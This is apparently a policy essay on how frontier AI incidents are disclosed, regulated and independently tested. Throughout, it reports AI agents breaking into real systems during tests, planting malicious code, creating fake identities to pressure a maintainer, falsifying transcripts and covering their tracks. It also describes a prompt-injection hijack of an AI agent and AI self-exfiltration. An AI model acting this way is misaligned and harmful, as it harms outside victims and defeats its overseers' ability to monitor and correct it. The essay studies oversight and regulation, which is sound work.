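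Anthropic had similar news at about the same time and published it six days after finding it. The two companies thus made opposite decisions with similar facts about the same contractor's tests, and US law left them largely free to do so. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a developer that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to publish it if there was no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

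The time developers took to report matters most to the argument for a third failure, but it is known for only one of the four incidents, in which the government was the victim and published its correspondence. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but nobody can calculate the delay without a date. The record therefore supports the claim that developers sometimes hold important facts for weeks before telling a government, but it provides very little evidence of how often they do.

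### What the record leaves out

The table contains only incidents that became public. GovAI points out that the public has learned of recent cases from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were broken into and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already require incident reports. The table would omit any incident that none of them noticed, or that those who noticed chose not to disclose.

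The gap also makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose two incidents happen in the middle of every month, and one becomes public after 30 days and the other after 300. The true average delay is 165 days. At the end of the first year, 11 of the fast cases are public but only 2 of the slow ones, so the known cases average about 72 days. A table compiled in the autumn of 2026 can't include a June incident that the developer won't admit to until 2027. More incidents are likely to surface, and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions a fourth case that Anthropic has since reported, after one of its researchers resigned over safety.

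All four rows also involve a model that broke into somebody else's computer system. The victim may notice the intrusion, and the developer has to warn the victim if it wants the weakness fixed. There would be no outside victim if an internal model quietly sabotaged a safety experiment, or if a test found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer could withhold facts like these most easily, and the record of 2026 contains no evidence about them in either direction.

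Outsiders must largely trust the developer even for the date that separates the two intervals. They can often date a break-in from the victim's records, but the date on which a company learned of it comes from the company. Giving a later date would make information the company withheld look like information it didn't have, and a developer facing a fine for late reporting would have a reason to give one. To check the date, a regulator would need the internal alerts and messages from which OpenAI's staff learned on 27 June what their agents were doing.

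## Does mandatory disclosure bring the information out?

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. The Californian and European duties are in force as of December 2026, and New York's starts on 1 January 2027. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI notified EU authorities, but according to GovAI, California officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

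### Three laws and one breach

California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53. New York's RAISE Act once differed from it considerably, but *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the RAISE Act's text with one that closely follows SB 53 and defines a reportable incident the same way. In Europe, the AI Act imposes the duty to disclose, and a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, provides the details.

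| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as California | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
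| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours in the same emergencies | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in an emergency, as in California | The Commission's AI Office |
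| Internal use | Same triggers; large developers also send summaries of any risk assessments, normally every quarter | Same as California | Uncertain unless a model involved is on the EU market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two American penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but it faces no fine under either state's law if it doesn't.

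New York's deadline is stricter than it looks because, as the National Law Review explains, the 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer therefore can't always wait for its investigation to finish. If RAISE covered the Medicare break-in, the four weeks OpenAI took to report it would be far too long.

Mandatory disclosure almost certainly doesn't bring the information out, and the Hugging Face attack shows why. SB 53 and RAISE define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Nobody has reported any injuries from the attack, or damage on that scale. The only other category that could require a report is deception, and there is a case for using it because some of the agents falsified their own transcripts. But the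 deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer is the first to judge whether it does, and can avoid reporting the attack by deciding that it doesn't.

### Why Europe got a report

The European reporting duty depends on the definition of "serious incident". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, legislators wrote that definition for AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use, and later applied it to the general-purpose models inside those products without adapting it. The only part that plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack is "serious harm to property", but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

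The Commission's guidelines avoid this problem by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. One of their examples is "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers it learned in training) out of a secure environment. Because the model itself carries out this kind of breach, the Institute concludes that the guidelines cover attacks by models as well as attacks on them. This reading is sensible, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

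The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and an internal research prototype carried out most of the attack. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face's systems began. The Institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that OpenAI then had to include the prototype in its report as "relevant information". If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument for not reporting at all.

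One report is weak evidence that the European law works, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so the report to Brussels revealed much less than it otherwise would have. The Commission also couldn't fine a developer under these rules when the attack took place, because that power began on 2 August. A better test is an incident that the developer could more easily have kept quiet. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. According to the Institute, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare break-in.

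### Widening the definition

California is trying to close the gap. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes an executive order of 18 September in which Governor Gavin Newsom asked for a definition that would include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Two months later, a state report recommended more incident reporting, state safety standards and emergency shutdown powers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and SB 53's definition still stands.

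The Institute for Law & AI has suggested wording that would require developers to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, any case in which a model got round its developer's controls, any unauthorised access to unreleased weights, and any damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was hurt. Staff can observe each of these events, so nobody would have to estimate how far catastrophic risk has risen. The Institute would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. It isn't publicly known whether the prototype behind the July attack passed SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

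GovAI makes seven recommendations. Mandatory reporting would also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the more serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make agents traceable to whoever runs them. Regulators would try out safe harbours, which protect companies from punishment for what they report early and candidly. They would also check that developers fix the failures and that the whole industry learns from them.

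The near-miss rule might have made a difference in July. A report on OpenAI's internal alert of 27 June would have been due on 30 June under New York's 72-hour deadline, and on 12 July under California's 15-day deadline, when the attack was already under way. But the staff who handled the alert didn't grasp its significance, so a law that required them to recognise a "near miss" might not have led to a report. The Institute's list of observable events would have worked better, at least by 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over a server.

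A wide definition, in turn, can produce too many trivial reports. OpenAI's summer review covered billions of runs. If agents bypassed some minor control in one run in a million, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and an official would have to find the few that mattered.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2024) raises this kind of difficulty in assessing the feasibility of four popular proposals, including disclosure. It argues that disclosure requires a precise account of what developers must disclose and an agency with the expertise to check their disclosures, even though the proposal looks cheap and uncontroversial. Three legislatures have since passed disclosure laws, but SB 53 may have passed partly because it requires little. A developer reporting an incident must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, state whether it involved internal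 use, and add a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The Institute finds nothing in the law that lets the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a second report.

### What silence costs a developer

Even a clear duty works only if developers prefer reporting to silence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses that choice. Suppose a violation carries a fine of $1 million and the government catches one violator in ten. Violators who stay silent then pay $100,000 on average. If the government sets the fine for confessing slightly below $100,000, they will confess. Deterrence is almost unchanged because violators still expect to pay nearly as much, and the government saves the cost of investigating people who have already come forward.

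SB 53 differs from this model because it fines developers for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. (It also fines large developers that break their own published safety rules.) A developer therefore compares the expected fine with the commercial cost of reporting, which could be far larger. Suppose a report would cost it $20 million in lost customers and a delayed launch. If it stays silent and is found out, it loses the same $20 million and pays a $1 million fine. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence is 0.1 × ($20 million + $1 million) = $2.1 million, against $20 million for reporting.

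More generally, if R is the commercial cost of reporting and p is the chance that silence is discovered, a developer that cares only about money will report when the fine exceeds R(1 − p)/p.

| Chance that silence is discovered | Fine needed when reporting costs $20 million |
|---|---|
| 10% | $180 million |
| 50% | $20 million |
| 90% | $2.2 million |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is enough to deter concealment only if the chance of discovery is above 95%. New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation is enough if the chance is above 87%. A company with $20 billion in turnover could face a European fine of up to $600 million, which in principle is enough if the chance is above about 3%, though a regulator would rarely impose the maximum.

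Concern for their reputation probably encourages developers to disclose more than American fines do. If being caught concealing something cost a developer another $200 million in lost sales, the expected cost of silence would be 0.1 × (20 + 1 + 200) = $22.1 million, and reporting would be cheaper. Anthropic published its three break-ins within a week of finding them, although US law did not clearly require it to.

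Some incidents are much more likely to be discovered than others. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, the company may have logs of the attack, and SB 53 lets members of the public file reports. But only employees are likely to know if an internal model sabotaged an experiment. SB 53 makes discovery more likely in such cases by forbidding developers to punish safety staff who tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Without employees who report, the fine has the least effect on disclosure of the facts that are easiest to hide.

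The same arithmetic helps to judge safe harbours. Suppose a different law fined developers $50 million for careless containment of a model, again with a one-in-ten chance of discovery and a commercial loss of $20 million if the news came out. The expected cost of staying silent would be 0.1 × (50 + 20) = $7 million. A developer with complete immunity from the fine would still lose $20 million by reporting, so it would stay silent.

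If the regulator also kept the report confidential, and this cut the commercial loss to $2 million, the developer would report. It would still report if the regulator charged it almost $5 million. That charge would keep the expected cost of carelessness at about $7 million, whereas complete immunity would lower it to $2 million. Kaplow and Shavell's argument therefore supports a reduced charge for developers that report, not complete immunity, and the reduction may achieve nothing without confidentiality.

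The Code already gives developers in Europe mild protection, since reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the AI Office could go further by presuming that developers who report all their incidents are acting in good faith, and by monitoring rather than punishing them. But the office would need a way to know that a developer had reported every incident.

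### When disclosure discourages testing

A developer can also avoid reporting bad news by never looking for it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model this objection mathematically. Each firm in the model makes a different product and doesn't know how much harm that product causes, but can pay to find out. Customers know the typical harm across all products but can't see whether a silent firm has tested its own.

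Suppose a million people value a product at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10. The product costs nothing to make and harms each user by either $2 or $6, with equal probability. Testing costs $300,000 for half of all firms and $700,000 for the other half. Each firm then sets the price that earns it the most, given what customers believe about the harm.

| | Profit if firms must disclose | Profit if firms may stay silent |
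|---|---|---|
| Tested, harm is $2 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Tested, harm is $6 | $0.4 million | $0.71 million |
| Not tested | $0.9 million | $0.71 million |
| Average gain from testing, before its cost | $0.1 million | $0.44 million |

Under mandatory disclosure, a test gains a firm only $100,000 on average, so no firm buys one. If firms may stay silent, those that can test for $300,000 do so, for two reasons. A firm with a bad result can pass as untested and earn $710,000 instead of $400,000. A firm that hasn't tested earns less than it would under mandatory disclosure, because customers suspect it of hiding a bad result.

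A right to stay silent therefore leads to more testing, but it can still be the worse rule, because tests cost money and customers of the silent firms don't know which products are harmful. In this example, the net benefit to society is $1.35 million per firm when firms must disclose and $1.25 million when they may stay silent. If every firm could test for $120,000, the right to stay silent would be the better rule. No firm would test under mandatory disclosure, since the gain would still be only $100,000, but all of them would test if they could stay silent, and the net benefit would be $1.38 million per firm. Polinsky and Shavell likewise prove that either rule can be better, and they could find no simple condition for telling which.

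Negligence liability doesn't change these results, because firms take the care the law requires and so never pay for the harm. Strict liability makes the two disclosure rules equivalent. Customers who know the firm will compensate them in full don't care how risky the product is, so a bad test result doesn't reduce demand and a firm gains nothing by hiding it. The firm still has a reason to test, because it can use the result to work out what its liability will cost and set its price accordingly.

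This equivalence is unlikely to hold for frontier AI. It requires firms to pay for all the harm they cause, which no developer could do after a catastrophe. Also, a developer reports to a regulator as well as to its customers. Strict liability might stop customers from worrying about a bad result, but a regulator could still delay the launch because of it.

Mandatory disclosure probably also discourages AI developers from looking for risks. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. As the Institute points out, a developer that assesses this risk less thoroughly also tells the state less. Reporting deadlines have a similar effect, because they start only when the developer discovers something. Anthropic found break-ins when it reviewed its old test runs. A less scrupulous company might have decided against such a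 review if each break-in it found had meant a compulsory report and a possible fine.

### Which laws require the tests

Governments could make testing compulsory too. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require firms to disclose the results, but they doubt whether regulators know enough. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test whether a mattress resists fire for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke is poisonous. A compulsory AI test could have similar omissions. OpenAI's own test of hacking skills, for instance, was not designed to detect coordination between agents.

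Only the European Union imposes a direct duty to test. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming). The Code adds that developers should report results from tests designed to bring out the model's full capabilities.

SB 53 and RAISE regulate testing indirectly. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities. California can fine a developer that skips a test included in its framework, but the developer chooses which tests to include. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The November state report proposes replacing this with independent testing at every stage of a model's development, which raises the question of who could carry it out.

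A duty to look for incidents is the equivalent of a duty to test. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that California require "reasonable incident detection procedures", so that a developer can't escape reporting by switching off its monitoring. The EU's AI Act already goes part of the way by requiring developers to track, document and report serious incidents. A duty to look matters more as the definition of an incident widens, because each new category of reportable event adds something developers would prefer not to find.

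### Near misses in aviation

Advocates of safe harbours often point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the US aviation regulator since 1976. The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

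The US Federal Aviation Administration first tried to collect safety reports from pilots itself, then handed the job to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the violation stays on record. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. The system has received more than two million reports.

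This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when the law protects them, and that the reports can contain warnings nobody else has. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, and NASA cautions that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

The comparison with AI is closest for the kind of failure that led to the TWA crash. A confidential system for reporting near misses might have warned developers that used the same contractor's faulty tests before Anthropic's review did. SB 53 as it stands would not have warned them, because the state can share incident reports with other parts of government but has no authority to share them with other developers.

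Aviation's success would be harder to repeat in AI for two reasons. A pilot gives up very little by filing a report, whereas an AI company may have to disclose facts that delay its most valuable product. Pilots also know they are fairly likely to be caught anyway, because air traffic controllers, radar or a colleague may have recorded the mistake. A closer match to aviation would be a system that let individual engineers report their own mistakes or worrying events without asking their employer.

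The other difficulty is keeping reports anonymous, since the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. If a report describes 1,000 agents escaping from a cybersecurity test, rivals could still guess which company it was with the name removed.

### Who should see the reports

Both American laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The public will instead get annual reports with anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Under an earlier version of SB 53, developers' risk assessments for internal models would have been published, but amendments made them confidential, according to a California Assembly analysis.

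Security concerns justify some of this secrecy. Confidentiality also reduces the commercial cost of reporting, and in the earlier example that cost determined whether the regulator received any information.

But some people need the information immediately. When a model breaks into someone's system, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the owner. Other American laws help only in particular cases. According to Merken and Scarcella, public companies have to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data was exposed in a breach. If an agent broke into a small company and read only its source code, it might trigger neither rule. Other developers that may have the same flaw also need a warning, and the Institute for Law & AI proposes letting California send them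 confidential alerts.

The public can usually wait to see the reports until the weakness is repaired, but seeing them helps it judge whether the government acted on them. Australians know how slowly OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in reached the prime minister's office because their government published the correspondence. Under California's rules, the same incident would at most be counted in an annual total.

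In aviation, NASA keeps the sources of near-miss reports confidential, while federal investigators publish their findings on serious accidents and name the airline. The same division would suit AI. Developers can easily conceal a near miss, so a regulator may hear about it only by promising confidentiality. That promise is less useful once a model has harmed somebody outside the company, because the regulator is more likely to find out anyway. A legislature could require a public account of those incidents, naming the developer, as soon as the victim has repaired the weakness or after a fixed period such as 90 days.

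## Can governments check developers' claims for themselves?

When Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In its written reasoning, Claude had kept calling the real internet a simulation, and Anthropic took that at face value. Anthropic later concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers re-ran part of the worst incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model, Mythos 5, mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

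A regulator that relied on the July account would have had prompt and candid information and still misunderstood the cause. A regulator learns from disclosure what the developer found and how the developer interprets it. Someone other than the developer has to examine the model or the records to judge whether that interpretation is right.

An outside tester can verify a claim by repeating the developer's test, or produce new information by running a test that nobody has tried. The new test is probably worth more. In the earlier example, knowing the truth about a possibly dangerous model was worth 18, but the result of a weak test was worth only 2.4. If the developer could report a pass whatever the result, its report would be worth nothing, and a government that repeated the same test would recover only the 2.4.

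Suppose the government instead designed a test that flagged 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. It would apply its rule to 34% of models and miss the 3% that were dangerous but passed, at an average cost of

0.34 × 40 + 0.03 × 100 = 16.6.

Doing nothing results in a loss of 30, so the better test is worth 13.4. A public tester that can only check the developer's calculations is therefore much less useful than one that can design its own tests, at least while developers' tests are weak.

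### Who can demand a model

Four public bodies show how much the arrangements differ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, and New York has just opened an evaluation centre at Binghamton University.

| | Access to closed models | Timing | Independence | Power to act on a bad result |
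|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | With the developer's consent | Often before release | Government staff, using whatever access the developer grants | Can publish and advise |
| US CAISI | With the developer's consent | Before and after release | Same as the UK | Can publish and advise |
| European Commission | Can demand documents and access to the model, including source code | Mainly after a model reaches the EU market | Its own staff, or independent experts it appoints | Can order fixes, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer |
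| New York's centre | No right of access reported | Will review safety frameworks under a law that starts in 2027 | University centre backed by $55 million in donations and capital | None of its own; the state can penalise developers |

The Commission is the only one of the four with a clear legal right to test a closed model against the developer's wishes. Under the AI Act it can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and a model that never reaches the EU market may fall outside the Act. It is also too early to judge how well these powers work.

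New York's centre will independently evaluate advanced systems and help the state's new AI office review developers' safety frameworks, according to the payments news site The Paypers. These frameworks set out what developers promise to do. Without a right to see the models, the centre could check whether a developer's promises are sensible but would need the developer's cooperation to find out whether it keeps them.

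Governments don't need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking skills of one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3. AISI has also found that two other recent open models perform about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government can therefore learn fairly soon what a given level of hacking skill looks like, but it can't find out whether a particular closed model obeys instructions by testing an open one.

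CAISI's work with OpenAI shows what voluntary testing can achieve. In 2025 the centre's staff looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf, and found two that were new to OpenAI. The staff at first thought attackers could not use the flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that they then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent's instructions, and about half of their attempts succeeded. An attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the customer on other websites. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It also reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which led to further fixes.

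OpenAI didn't know about these flaws and acted once it learned of them, so the testing worked. But a developer loses little by admitting to a security bug that it can fix the next day, and it gains a safer product. Voluntary testing is harder to rely on when the finding concerns the model's own behaviour and might delay a launch.

### An accident in a government test

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent has to break into. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. The testers gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

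On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
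| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

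The rate of nine runs in 43, about 21%, is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent also left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people, because AISI had not thought it necessary. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

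OpenAI (2026) says that it did not know until AISI told it on 3 August, six days after the security alert. For those six days the government had the logs and OpenAI didn't, which reversed the usual information gap.

Anthropic already knew part of this, having found by 24 July that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during another company's test. But in the incidents Anthropic found, each instance of Claude worked alone and never tried to conceal what it had done. AISI's agents left help for other agents and covered their tracks. AISI therefore accidentally produced information that neither developer had.

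Several decisions followed. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two sets of incidents that included the AISI test. Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its pre-release models and resumed them on 31 August with new safeguards. Reuters links that suspension to the three break-ins that Anthropic itself had found. Because the two discoveries came within days of each other, nobody outside the company can tell how much AISI's finding contributed. OpenAI promised to review its terms for outside testing of its models, including who may switch off safeguards and how quickly testers must report an incident.

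AISI had to change its practice too. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It caught the agents through its general security monitoring because it had no system for watching the test as it ran. Testers now have to justify internet access each time, and AISI is adding live monitoring that can block an agent. Government testing can itself create risk, because finding out the worst a model can do requires running it with the safeguards off.

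### When the tester and the developer disagree

AISI then built a test based on these accidents and used it on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September. The agent gets a difficult hacking exercise that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and finds that it apparently has internet access. Other language models simulate everything it touches, so it can't reach any real system. The test checks whether the agent will attempt a supply-chain attack by planting malicious code in software that other people will install.

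OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, gives the result as 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, Astra still attacked in 2 of 500 runs. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

On 28 September AISI published its own figures. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The gap between 12% and 29.2% may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting, so the two figures shouldn't be treated as measurements of the same thing. This is why a regulator needs to know how a figure was measured as well as the figure itself.

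The comparison with Sol matters more because it ranks the two models in the opposite order from OpenAI's own evidence. The system card describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. To estimate this, OpenAI replayed 54,218 ordinary coding tasks from its own staff with each model, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. On AISI's near-impossible hacking exercises, however, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

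Both results can be right, since the tasks are so different. But a regulator with only OpenAI's figures would reasonably have concluded that the new model was less likely than the old one to go out of bounds. AISI found a situation in which the new model was more likely to. OpenAI disclosed this, printing AISI's main findings in its own document.

OpenAI published the card on 3 September, the day it began releasing Astra, so it had AISI's finding before the release and went ahead. The card describes new safeguards, such as monitoring whenever the model uses tools, but attributes them to the Hugging Face attack and to OpenAI's own experience with Astra. OpenAI had already found that the model could break out of a browser and take control of the computer underneath, and had placed it at the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. AISI's result may have influenced the safeguards privately,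 but there is no public sign that it changed a decision, and AISI had no power to require a change.

Testers also need enough access to run many tests, because rare misbehaviour is easy to miss. If a model misbehaves in 2 of every 500 runs (0.4%), a test of 122 runs, the size of AISI's July exercise, has a 61% chance of finding no misbehaviour. A regulator would therefore learn very little about behaviour this rare from a clean result in a test of that size.

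AISI's most recent result surprised its testers. They had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its median run cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none of its runs.

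The network was easier to attack than most real ones in some respects. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that it had no human defenders and that a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI already knew that the Astra models were dangerously good at hacking, so the test mainly informed people outside the company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling every organisation to revisit its risk assessments, which organisations can do without any new AI law.

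### Who hires the checker

Governments can also leave the checking to private companies. This needs fewer public testers, but the result depends heavily on who chooses and who pays the checker.

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law, not whether its models are dangerous, so a developer could pass by following an undemanding safety framework. If Illinois follows the usual practice in company audits, the developer will choose and pay the auditor.

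Suppose four auditors would find a serious flaw with probabilities of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. A developer that wants to avoid bad findings would hire the last one, so the flaw would have a 30% chance of being found. If a public authority assigned one of the four at random, the chance would be 60%.

A registry of approved auditors, the approach California has taken, would help by excluding the weakest auditors. If registration required an auditor to find at least half of such flaws, the auditor a developer prefers would have a 50% chance of finding one, compared with 70% for an auditor chosen at random. But a developer could still choose the auditor nearest the minimum standard. Some developers might prefer a strict auditor to impress their customers, though they are probably the ones that least need auditing.

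*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues, describes a two-year pollution-control experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For some plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second measurement. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. A regulator can't remeasure an AI model's risk as easily as a plant's emissions, but it could assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund without any new science.

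Evaluators embedded in a developer would have much better access to the evidence than an annual auditor. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see internal models and logs long before a release, access that none of the American laws or the public testers can guarantee. But the promises are voluntary, so each developer decides whom to admit and could later change the terms.

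Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate its break-ins gives some idea of what good terms look like. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, though Anthropic says it will allow as much time as METR needs. OpenAI limited METR's study of the Hugging Face attack to one week of events. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, so the developer's influence comes from controlling access rather than from fees.

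This arrangement produced a result before METR had started. While collecting transcripts to hand over in August, Anthropic noticed a group of test runs that its July search had missed. One contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The prospect of an outside reader had made the company check its own records again, which a summary written for a regulator would be less likely to do.

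Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would make outside evaluation compulsory for the largest developers, including itself. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes evaluators who would register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours. This duty is the bill's most useful contribution to the information problem, because an ordinary auditor or insurer can keep bad news between itself and its client. The law firm's summary does not cover who would choose or pay the evaluators, and judging by the Gujarat evidence, those details matter most.

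The government would have only narrow power to act on such a warning. It could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic, and only from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. AISI's finding about Astra probably wouldn't meet that test, because an attack in a simulation is weak proof of an imminent disaster. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so it could displace the Illinois audits before they begin. It is an early draft, and Congress is considering several competing bills.

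### What outside testers depend on

The main weakness of the British and American arrangements is that developers can refuse access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, weeks after it had reported the misbehaviour of Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was working to widen access to the model. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the exclusion, but if AISI had a legal right of access, it would not need to prove this. A tester that relies on developers' consent has to consider, each time it publishes an unwelcome result, whether it will get to test the next model.

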